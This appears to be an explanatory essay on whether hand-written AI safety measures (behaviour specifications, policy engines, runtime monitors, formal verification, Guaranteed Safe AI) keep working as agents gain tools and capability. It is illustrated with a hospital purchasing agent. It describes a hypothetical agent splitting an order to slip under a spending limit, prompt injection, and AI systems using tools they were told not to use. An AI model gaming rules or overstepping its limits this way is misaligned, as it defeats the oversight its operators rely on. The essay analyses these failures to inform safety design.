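# Do hand-designed safety architectures for AI scale with capability and complexity?

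## What a hand-designed safety architecture is and what it means for one to scale

A hand-designed safety architecture is a set of rules, limits, monitors or proofs that people write to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe by construction. "By construction" means that safety should follow from how engineers built the system, so an outsider can read the design and tell which behaviour it excludes. A spending limit in a payment program is a small example. Larger ones include long documents on how a chatbot should treat every kind of request, and mathematical proofs about the software around the chatbot.

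The alternative is learned safety, safe behaviour that a model acquires in training without anyone writing it out as explicit rules. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. If it later refuses to help a burglar, the refusal comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a line of code, and developers find out how far that tendency extends mainly by testing. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, compares clear rules with a model's own judgment. Rules are more transparent and predictable, and they make violations easier to spot, but they don't cover every situation and can lead to bad outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. Judgment adapts better to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic generally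 prefers judgment and reserves firm rules for cases such as those where an error would have severe consequences.

### A purchasing agent in a hospital

Much of the current work on explicit design concerns agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, databases or code, over many steps. Imagine a hospital that lets an agent do its purchasing. At first the agent has 3 tools, with which it can search supplier catalogues, read the stock database and place orders. The purchasing office writes 10 rules for it:

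1. Buy only from suppliers on the approved list.
2. Spend no more than $5,000 on one order.
3. Spend no more than $40,000 in one week.
4. Get a pharmacist's approval before ordering a controlled drug.
5. Order nothing whose stock is above its reorder level.
6. Keep three days' supply of every item on the critical list.
7. Place no second order for an item while the first is outstanding.
8. Accept nothing that expires within six months.
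9. Deliver only to the hospital's own addresses.
10. Send no patient data to suppliers.

Over the next two years the hospital connects more tools, until the agent has 40. It can now email suppliers, sign contracts, pay invoices, arrange returns, read the operating-theatre schedule and lend stock to other hospitals.

The 10 rules are a specification, which is an explicit statement, in words or in logic, of what a system must or must not do. A specification gap is a situation for which the specification gives no answer, a wrong answer or two conflicting answers. The hospital's specification has all three kinds of gap even before the hospital adds any tools. If a supplier offers to lease an infusion pump, no rule specifies whether a lease counts as an order. Rule 5 gives the wrong answer in the week before an expected flu wave, when the hospital should stock up. And if three days' supply of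 a critical drug costs $6,000 and the supplier sells it only as one lot, rule 6 requires an order that rule 2 forbids.

### Four forms of explicit design

A behaviour document is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines a fairly small set of hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, with a larger set of defaults, which they can. A "chain of command" ranks instructions by their source to settle which one prevails in a conflict. Where no mechanical rule would work, the document gives lists of considerations and worked examples. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for human readers. It describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, usually up to three months ahead of what its models already do. People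 write the specification, but the models have to learn to follow it through training.

A policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules and allows or blocks it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one that became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call by default, and each permission allows some calls through. The check runs outside the model because hostile text in an email or a web page can make a language model ignore its instructions, an attack that engineers call prompt injection. Such text can't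 override the fixed rules that a separate program applies.

In the research system *NOMOS* (2026), such a rule contains an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition, and the sentence of the written policy that it enforces. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks the call until its condition holds. The hospital's rule 4 would become a precondition on the ordering tool, with the condition "a pharmacist has approved". The engine takes its facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, so the agent cannot unlock the order by claiming that the pharmacist agreed. To enforce rules that depend on earlier actions, *Sapien* (2026) turns a policy into a state machine that advances after each completed call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget, but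 only within one session. The hospital's weekly limit would require a total kept across sessions. In *Agentao* (2026), the engine can also ask a person instead of allowing or denying a call itself.

A policy engine can block an order but cannot place one, so it is of little use for rule 6, the duty to keep critical items in stock. A runtime monitor with fallback suits that rule better. In this design, which has roots in aircraft control, a simple checker monitors a complex controller and switches to a simple, safe one when a limit is near. Engineers do not need to understand the complex controller fully if they can trust the checker and the fallback, both of which they can keep small. In the hospital, the checker might read the stock of critical items every hour. When an item falls to six days' supply, the checker stops the agent from ordering that item and starts a fixed routine that buys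 the usual quantity from the usual supplier. If delivery takes two days, switching at three days' supply would be too late to keep the rule.

The last form is the formally verified component. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification in every case the proof covers, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. Engineers cannot currently prove much about the behaviour of a large language model as a whole, so they verify parts around it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) combines formal verification with a policy engine. The policy is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and the system checks every proposed tool call against it. After a denial, the system can search for a similar call that preserves the user's intent and prove that the policy allows it, without calling the model. AWS applies proof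 to the rules themselves. Its analysis software translates each rule into a formula and finds errors such as a refund rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once.

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If a fraudulent company is on the hospital's approved list, a verified engine will still pass the company's orders. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the same distinction for rule-based checks in general, noting that a deterministic check always gives the same decision for the same inputs, but that this does not make the decision correct or the rules complete.

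Most real systems mix written and learned parts. In the AWS engine, a written rule can use a classifier, a model trained to recognise some category of text. The classifier scores how closely a message resembles a prompt-injection attack, and the rule blocks the tool call if the score passes a threshold. A person chose the threshold, but the score comes from a trained model, so the rule can block or allow the wrong calls when the classifier makes mistakes.

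Developers also stack safeguards so that one might catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, even though their designers counted them as independent. Suppose the hospital's policy engine and runtime monitor read their spending limits from the same table, and a clerk enters $50,000 instead of $5,000. Both will then approve the same order that exceeds the correct limit.

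### Complexity and capability

A system can outgrow its rules by becoming more complex or more capable, and discussions of scaling often confuse the two. Complexity grows when a system gains tools, parts or settings, as in the hospital's move from 3 tools to 40. A system becomes more capable when it finds more ways to reach a goal, even with the tools it already has.

Suppose the hospital keeps its 3 tools and 10 rules but replaces the model inside the agent with a better one. A department needs $12,000 of surgical gloves. The old model hit the $5,000 limit and referred the purchase to the purchasing office. The new one places three $4,000 orders, each for a different glove size, which breaks neither the limit on a single order nor the ban on repeat orders. Rule 2 always had this gap, but it did no harm until the agent had a model capable of finding it.

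When a system grows more complex, somebody has to connect each new tool and can ask then which rules it needs. Its capability may grow without warning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that the model's supplier may update it outside the control of those who built a product on it. The hospital's agent could become more inventive without the hospital having changed anything.

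Greater capability can also make rules unnecessary. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but its newer models learn to do this in training. But OpenAI also argues that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models become more capable and act more on their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes in both directions. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, after the release of ChatGPT Agent, and in August 2026 it removed guidance for models that predate reasoning. The number of rules alone can therefore be misleading, because a specification may shrink either when the model has improved or when its developers have given up on a problem.

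### Five measurable questions

"Does it scale?" is too loose a question to test unless it is split into five narrower ones. A given architecture may do well on some of these and badly on others.

The hospital's specification began with 10 rules for 3 tools. If rules grew in proportion to tools, 40 tools would need about 133. But some hazards arise only when tools are combined. Reading the theatre schedule and emailing a supplier are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can reveal when a particular patient will have surgery. If every pair of tools needed its own rule, 40 tools would require 780 rules. W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of control and communication), holds that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the distinct disturbances it must absorb. One general rule may deal with many disturbances, so how fast the specification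 grows depends largely on how often designers can find such rules.

The second question is how fast the time needed for checking grows. The engine has to check each action while the agent waits, and somebody has to check the rules for conflicts. The time these two checks take can grow at very different rates, so a system that checks an action in milliseconds may still have rules that take weeks to analyse.

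Another measure is upkeep, the work that each change requires. One can count the rules that people edit and the hours they spend on review whenever the hospital adds a tool or replaces a model. Even a small edit can loosen a rule by accident. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The added condition makes the rule look stricter but actually loosens it, because an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old rule blocked, now goes through.

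Coverage is the share of situations for which the specification gives the right answer. The answer has to be right because an engine that blocks everything by default has an answer to every request. Nobody has a list of all the situations an agent might meet, and people dispute whether anyone could write a full specification even in principle. In practice, coverage is estimated from a sample of situations. *ToolGuardian* recommends, among other things, checking which rules a set of test cases exercises, deliberately adding errors to the rules to see whether the tests catch them, and using scenarios from independent authors.

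The last thing to measure is how much the architecture reduces the agent's usefulness, meaning the share of legitimate work that it blocks, delays or passes to a person. A hospital that blocks every order will avoid bad purchases but run out of supplies. AWS describes two common ways to lose usefulness. A developer can hard-code the workflow, which removes the uncertainty but also most of the reason for using an agent. Or people can approve the agent's actions one by one, which sacrifices autonomy and tires the approvers, whose attention the safeguard depends on.

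Whether a given set of answers is good enough depends on the use. Engineers make that judgment in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues write that in aviation or nuclear power, the argument is largely settled from the time engineers validate the design until the next design change or certification. They argue that developers of an AI system have to keep updating the argument. Scaling therefore includes the work of keeping it true. AWS states a separate condition, that people must find the policies easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

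The claim being tested is that hand-designed safety architectures do not scale, meaning that as an AI system grows in complexity or capability, at least one of the five measures worsens faster than the architecture's maintainers can compensate. The opposing claim is that sound design and good tools let people keep all five within manageable limits as the system grows.

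## Arguments over whether safe behaviour can be written down in advance

Measuring how fast a specification grows assumes that people can write an adequate one. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks they can and that the field has neglected the job. On Twitter in 2021, he criticised people who fear a catastrophe from AI for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in the field was saying "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages that would set out, for each area of application, specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances, meaning how often, or by how much, a system may miss its target.

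Steven Byrnes quotes both remarks and rejects the proposal in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a capable person can. Byrnes has worked on AGI safety since 2021. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He saw them at work but doesn't claim to be an expert in their methods.

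### What high-reliability engineering requires

Byrnes describes the practice of those colleagues roughly like this:

1. Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
2. They know the conditions it will meet, such as temperatures, vibration, loads and deliberate attack.
3. They understand the device well enough to calculate its overall performance from the tolerances of its parts. The calculation includes the chance that parts fail, which usually leads to redundancy, safety margins and inspections.
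4. They compare the calculation with simulations and laboratory tests. A test should produce many measurements rather than a pass or a fail, because a mismatch can reveal something the engineers left out.
5. They rely on the device only after realistic full-scale tests whose measurements also match the calculation.
6. They check the code against the design and the design against real needs, in an organisation that investigates faults and near misses.

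The solar probe was an exception to the fifth item. Nobody could test the instrument inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand, yet it worked the first time. Byrnes puts most weight on the third item because engineers with enough understanding can design for conditions they cannot reproduce.

A sensor's required behaviour can be specified in one sentence. It must report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits. Byrnes contrasts this with an owner who wants an AGI to earn $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because none existed. A specification of the right actions would have had to describe work that nobody could yet imagine. The owner wants the AGI because nobody can supply those instructions, and it would make too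 many decisions, too quickly, for people to judge each one.

This argument against listing what a system should do is hard to answer, but its strength depends on the job. Hospitals have bought surgical gloves for decades and can describe the routine in some detail. The argument applies to a hospital's purchasing agent only to the extent that the hospital wants the agent to invent new ways of working.

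Byrnes still calls engineering standards the bare minimum for AGI, because people will get no second attempt if such systems gain an opportunity to take power irreversibly and use it badly. The specification would presumably cover the system's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions. He admits that he doesn't know what such a specification or its tests would look like, and he doubts that AI companies have the skill, culture or time for the work. He and Achiam both want rigour, but they disagree about whether hundreds of pages of required behaviour would provide any. Some specialists in critical systems take a similar view to Achiam's. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how the assurance practice used for systems such as aircraft flight control might support AI developers' safety frameworks.

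### Prohibitions by the letter and in the spirit

One reply to Byrnes is that an AGI could be given limits instead of a script, just as Bezos had to invent his business but could do so without breaking the law. Byrnes answers that an AGI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, a long list is unnecessary, because "Don't do bad things" would work as well. He sees no reason why an AGI that reliably obeys the spirit of 300 pages should be easier to build than one that does the same for that single sentence, and nobody knows how to build either.

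The hospital's split glove orders obeyed the $5,000 limit but defeated its purpose. The purchasing office can forbid split orders once it has seen one, but a more capable model may find a gap that nobody has thought of. Models may also break a rule outright. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog, mentions research in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had explicit instructions not to use.

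The second half of the argument is weaker because it conflates whether a system will obey with what it should do. Byrnes is right that longer rules don't make a system more willing to obey, but they do give it information. Even a perfectly well-meaning agent could not deduce from "Don't do bad things" that a particular hospital wants a person to review purchases above $5,000 rather than $8,000. OpenAI makes a similar case against replacing its Model Spec with a phrase like "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which trade-off between values to make. With only the short phrase, people would also have no written rules to debate about what a model should refuse, and the model would decide.

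The dilemma also assumes that a system must read the whole list in one way. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) proposes a mixture he calls reasonable compliance. The AI follows the specification precisely where it is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit in a way that people would find reasonable. Barak would judge reasonableness by the likely view of a jury of ordinary people. He prefers this approach to deriving conduct from a few moral principles. He points out that countries run on hundreds of thousands of pages of constitutions, laws and regulations, with courts to settle contradictions, and that people have trusted doctors and lawyers partly because these professionals follow their codes even when they think breaking them would serve the greater good.

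Barak would leave decisions to break the rules to humans, and he accepts the drawback that an AI built on his plan would never act like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm instead of passing it up the chain of command.

He also says that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such compliance to a chosen level of reliability, maintain it when attackers supply part of the input, or automatically find and resolve contradictions in a specification. Another difficulty with his scheme is that the model has to judge whether a rule is clear in the case at hand. The agent that split the glove order, for example, could say that rule 2 was clear and that it followed the rule precisely.

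### Incomplete rules among people

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare a misspecified AI objective with what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not state what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and every extra clause takes effort to negotiate. They still work because law, custom and shared norms supply the missing terms. A purchasing clerk told to cut costs will not buy stolen gloves, even if nobody has mentioned stolen goods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI that can draw on the same norms.

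A commenter under Byrnes's post reached a similar position by considering the law. The human Bezos already worked under a long list of legal prohibitions, which leave so much open that societies have courts to interpret them. The commenter still thought the list was a good starting point for an AGI.

If this is right, a gap in the specification is not in itself a reason to reject explicit design, because people have never had a complete specification. But safety then depends on whatever fills the gaps. In an AI system, that would be norms the model absorbed in training, so the written rules can stay short only as long as this learned safety is sound. The human arrangement also relies on conditions that may not hold for an AI. Courts usually act after the harm, which is tolerable because one clerk can do only limited damage before somebody notices. An agent that places thousands of orders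 an hour could do far more in that time.

### Short specifications and reliable parts

Some engineers who replied to Byrnes proposed specifying less. One recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis, in which designers specify unacceptable outcomes and the system states in which outside events could cause them. If lightning must not strike a device, the design must prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, but nobody needs to describe everything else it does. This method suits hazards with a few recognisable precursors. It is harder to apply to an agent that can send email, because the agent could leak a patient's name in nearly any state in which it has that name.

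Anton Troynikov suggested limiting measurable physical resources. Nobody can predict an AGI's business plan, but engineers can cap its computing power and electricity and build an off switch for its data centre that is not connected to any network. Such a switch is far simpler than the system it controls, so the methods on Byrnes's list apply to it. The switch would stop an AGI that still depends on that data centre. Operators would still have to work out when to press it, and it would not protect against harm that takes little electricity, such as a fraudulent contract.

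Another commenter wanted high reliability for narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single run of a language model against certain kinds of attack. The commenter compared this to the work of car makers, which saves lives without solving every problem of road traffic. Byrnes replied that such a figure applies only to the conditions of the test. A car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and fail almost every time at speed in cold rain. He uses "reliability" for performance under the tested conditions and "robustness" for performance that survives a change of conditions. He argues that language models are more reliable than robust, since after years of work nobody has made one that resists every attempt to persuade it to break its rules.

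Another commenter argued that a data centre would run many AIs, and that if 99.9% of them behaved well, engineers could use known methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, if three redundant checkers each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same action only once in a billion. But three copies of one model may well miss the same actions, a common-cause failure that would make them little better than a single checker.

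Someone with long experience of large cloud systems wrote that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further step costs far more than the one before. Systems also lose features and change more slowly, because engineers leave out whatever is too complicated to prove correct. A hospital that wanted its agent to meet such a standard might have to limit it to 3 tools.

The most practical reply is that written specifications already guide the models people use. One commenter, who broadly shares Byrnes's view of AGI, pointed out that much of the safety work at AI laboratories consists of writing a large specification, which grows as models become more capable. The warning that AGI will be different sounds abstract to people who see that work succeed. OpenAI tests its models against as many statements in the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports broad improvement over time,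 a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer policies.

OpenAI also explains why its models still depart from the document. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new one, as in Byrnes's example of the car in the rain. OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to capture everything important. As systems become more autonomous, it expects trust to depend more on dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well and staying within the authority a user has given. On this point, OpenAI's position in 2026 is closer to Byrnes's than Achiam's 2022 tweets would suggest.

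### The Bitter Lesson and its safety corollary

A separate objection comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. He says researchers repeatedly build their own understanding into a system, which helps at first and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and somebody eventually overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

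The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with neural networks, which keep only a few built-in assumptions. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should build in only the methods by which a system can discover that complexity.

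Some safety researchers conclude from this that a safety method should get better as it receives more computing power. One proposal is a monitor whose predictions become more accurate the longer it computes. The hospital's $5,000 limit does not improve in this way, because a faster computer will only apply the same rule sooner.

Sutton's cases are about performance, however, and apply only partly to safety. In all of them, people still supplied the target. The rules of chess define a win, and a speech recogniser's output can be checked against a transcript. Search and learning replaced human knowledge of how to reach the target, whereas a safety specification states what the target is. The standard of success also differs. A chess program that loses one game in 1,000 is superb, but an agent that sends one payment in 1,000 to a fraudster is a liability, however good its average. Sutton credits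 his favoured methods with finding good approximations, which may not be good enough when there are things an agent must never do.

His lesson does apply where a safety rule depends on recognising something. A programmer who tries to list every sign of a forged invoice is in much the same position as the vision researchers who listed edges, and a trained classifier will probably do better. But the decision to pay nothing on a forged invoice has to come from the hospital, however much data is available. The corollary is also compatible with hand-written limits if people write down what must hold and a computer searches for a proof that it does, using as much computing power as needed.

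### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) builds a research programme on that division of labour. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model need not describe everything, but it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution by including more possibilities than can really occur.

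Suppose the hospital must never run out of a certain drug, and the world model assumes that the wards use at most 30 vials a day and that a delivery takes at most 4 days. The wards can then use at most 30 × 4 = 120 vials between order and delivery. If the verifier shows that the agent always orders before stock drops below 120, the drug cannot run out in the world model. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, provided the agent can affect the stock only in ways that the world model includes. This makes the approach very attractive to anyone worried about scaling, because the hospital could replace the AI model behind the agent every month and keep the guarantee, as long as either the verifier checked each new version or software outside the agent enforced the ordering rule.

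If a strike stretches deliveries to 6 days, the wards may need 180 vials and run out. The proof is still valid, but only for a hospital whose deliveries never take more than 4 days. The designers could have assumed 10 days to be safe, but they would then have to reorder at 300 vials, and more of the drug would expire on the shelf. A more cautious world model makes the system less useful, so somebody has to decide how cautious it should be.

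*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research priorities and acknowledges that such world models are still hard to build. It also describes related work on extracting what a trained model knows into verified code, though not all knowledge can be extracted this way. For example, a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

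### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticises the world model. He argues that proofs concern symbols, and that no engineered system in the physical world has been proved to behave well. His best example is the Mars lander that delivered the Perseverance rover in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

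The threats people most want AI safety to prevent are harder to model than a landing. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. In 2024 Google researchers mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that anyone could even define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when taken out of context.

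Defenders said that Dickson had chosen the wrong target. Agustín Martinez Suñe pointed out that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Another commenter accused Dickson of replacing the actual proposals with impossible ones. One proposal was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This requires a list of sequences rather than a simulation of the body, and doesn't involve proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless.

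The second reply preserves a useful class of guarantees but gives up a larger one. A machine that refuses to make listed pathogens can still make an unlisted one, so there is still a specification gap, now in the list. Allowing probabilities helps less than it may seem to, because a calculated probability is only as good as the model behind it. For example, if the model assumes 4-day deliveries, a calculated 1-in-10,000 chance of running out of a drug is unreliable during a strike.

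Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson and others at length. The hardest case raised in the discussion beneath the post is AI able to exploit human psychology, which Ammann had suggested the approach could deal with. One critic asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, or even a specification that forbids exploiting it. Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world resembles the model. A monitor can check whether it still does, for example by raising an alarm when a delivery is 5 days late. A commenter in the same discussion therefore went too far in claiming that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

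In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He thinks a plan to rely on such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Proving a system safe would not resolve this economic objection, because customers may still buy a rival that does much more.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2025 and 2026

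The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, first author on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Its original aims, from early 2024, were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* set out a plan for one team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

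ARIA cancelled that strand before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says it changed course because events had ruled that out. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

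In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (May 2026), Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by enabling large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software and hardware. Ammann starts from a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly with system size, and she is betting that AI can change this. By August 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals continuously, reviewing them every quarter, and expected to fund a small number.

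The change of course partly supports both sides. Proof is a form of explicit design that improves with better AI, because a small trusted program can check a proof no matter which system found it. This is close to what the corollary to the Bitter Lesson requires. The larger ambition of putting powerful AI itself behind a verified gate lost priority because AI advanced too quickly and agreement came too slowly. Nobody has shown that such a gate works or that it is technically impossible.

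Ammann says that as proof search grows, trust depends more on the specifications people write and the assumptions around them, which humans have to understand and audit. A faster prover doesn't eliminate that work. One team in the programme, studying the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on modelling supply chains and finding where AI might help.

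### What further argument cannot settle

Reasoning alone can establish that people cannot list the right actions for work that nobody has yet invented, and that a proof applies only to what it models. It cannot show how often a capable AI model will exploit a gap, or how many rules a realistic agent needs. Mathematics can show more about what follows from an incomplete objective, but only observation can show how often harmful gaps occur in a hospital or a bank.

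Two disagreements between Byrnes and Barak explain much of the rest of their dispute. Byrnes thinks that only deep understanding can justify trust in a system under new conditions. Barak replies, in effect, that people already manage companies and large software systems that nobody fully understands, by holding them to technical requirements, regulations and contracts. Both can point to real engineering. The solar probe had to work at the first attempt, whereas a company that breaks a contract can usually pay damages and carry on. So which approach suits AI depends partly on whether people can recover from its worst failures.

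Barak and Byrnes also disagree about what future AI will be. Barak assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of today's models, so methods that work now offer some guide to later ones. Byrnes expects the AI that can run a company for years to be something other than a language model, and he argues that gradual progress would not help even if he is wrong about that. Similarly, someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere learns little from testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. The comparison holds if danger appears only past a threshold. If failures become gradually more frequent as models improve, tests on weaker models would give warning, and experiments on current models can at least look for that pattern.

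## Mathematical results on rules, gaps and the cost of checking

Rulebooks are hard to scale partly because combinations of tools multiply faster than the tools themselves. If the hospital's purchasing agent has 3 tools, they form 3 pairs and one triple. If it has 40, they form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, which is 260 times as many pairs from about 13 times as many tools. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, and 40 tools have about 1.1 trillion combinations of all sizes. Reviewing a new tool therefore takes longer as the collection grows. A reviewer who considers it alongside each existing tool has 3 pairs to check for the fourth tool and 39 for the fortieth.

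Most of these combinations are harmless, and nobody would write a rule for each. The hospital could approve tools one at a time, without considering combinations, if it could trust that tools that are safe alone are also safe together.

### Tools that are safe only apart

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that sets of capabilities that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. It models a system as a list of capabilities and a list of rules for combining them. Each rule specifies some capabilities and what becomes possible when all of them are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set can lead to. One finds it by applying every rule whose conditions the set meets, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result.

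Suppose one of the hospital's tools reads an archive of confidential contracts that list each supplier's prices, and another sends email to outside addresses. The forbidden result is that a supplier learns a rival's prices. An agent with only one of the tools cannot cause this, because it takes the archive tool to read the prices and the email tool to send them. If one agent has both tools, or if two agents with one tool each can exchange messages, a leak is possible and the closure contains the forbidden result. The proof needs only two capabilities, one forbidden result and one combination rule.

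The problem arises only when a result requires several capabilities at once. If every result followed from a single capability, two tools together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone, and approving each tool separately would be enough. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security engineers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into harmful ones.

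Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Such dependencies can be harmless. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. Nobody knows in how many of the runs the combination of tools was dangerous. Software identified the dependencies in one collection, and two people who labelled a tenth of those runs by hand largely agreed with each other. Spera had planned to repeat the study on two more collections but had no results from them yet. Spera also has a commercial interest in the subject through an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

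Checking one particular set of tools is quick, because the time needed to compute a closure grows in proportion to the length of the lists. With 60 capabilities and results, and 200 combination rules of at most three conditions each, the computation takes roughly 660 elementary steps. The hospital can therefore check all 40 tools as a single set every time it adds one. But the check relies on combination rules that somebody has to write, so it will miss that an archive and an email account together make a leak possible if nobody listed that combination.

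A hospital with many agents might also want a list of the smallest dangerous combinations, to see quickly which agents must never work together. Spera calls these minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one tool is removed. According to Spera, deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete. If the answer to a problem in the class coNP is no, a single counterexample quickly proves it. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every yes.

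This claim looks wrong as Spera states it. One can test whether a given set of 10 tools is a minimal unsafe set with 11 quick checks, by computing the closure of the whole set and of each of the 10 smaller sets that leave out one tool. The hard part is finding all the minimal unsafe sets, because there can be so many. Suppose the hospital's 40 tools form 20 pairs of interchangeable tools, and a fraud requires one tool from each pair. That fraud alone has 2^20, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets. If no harm requires more than three of the 40 tools, there are at most 9,880 minimal unsafe sets, which is a long but manageable list.

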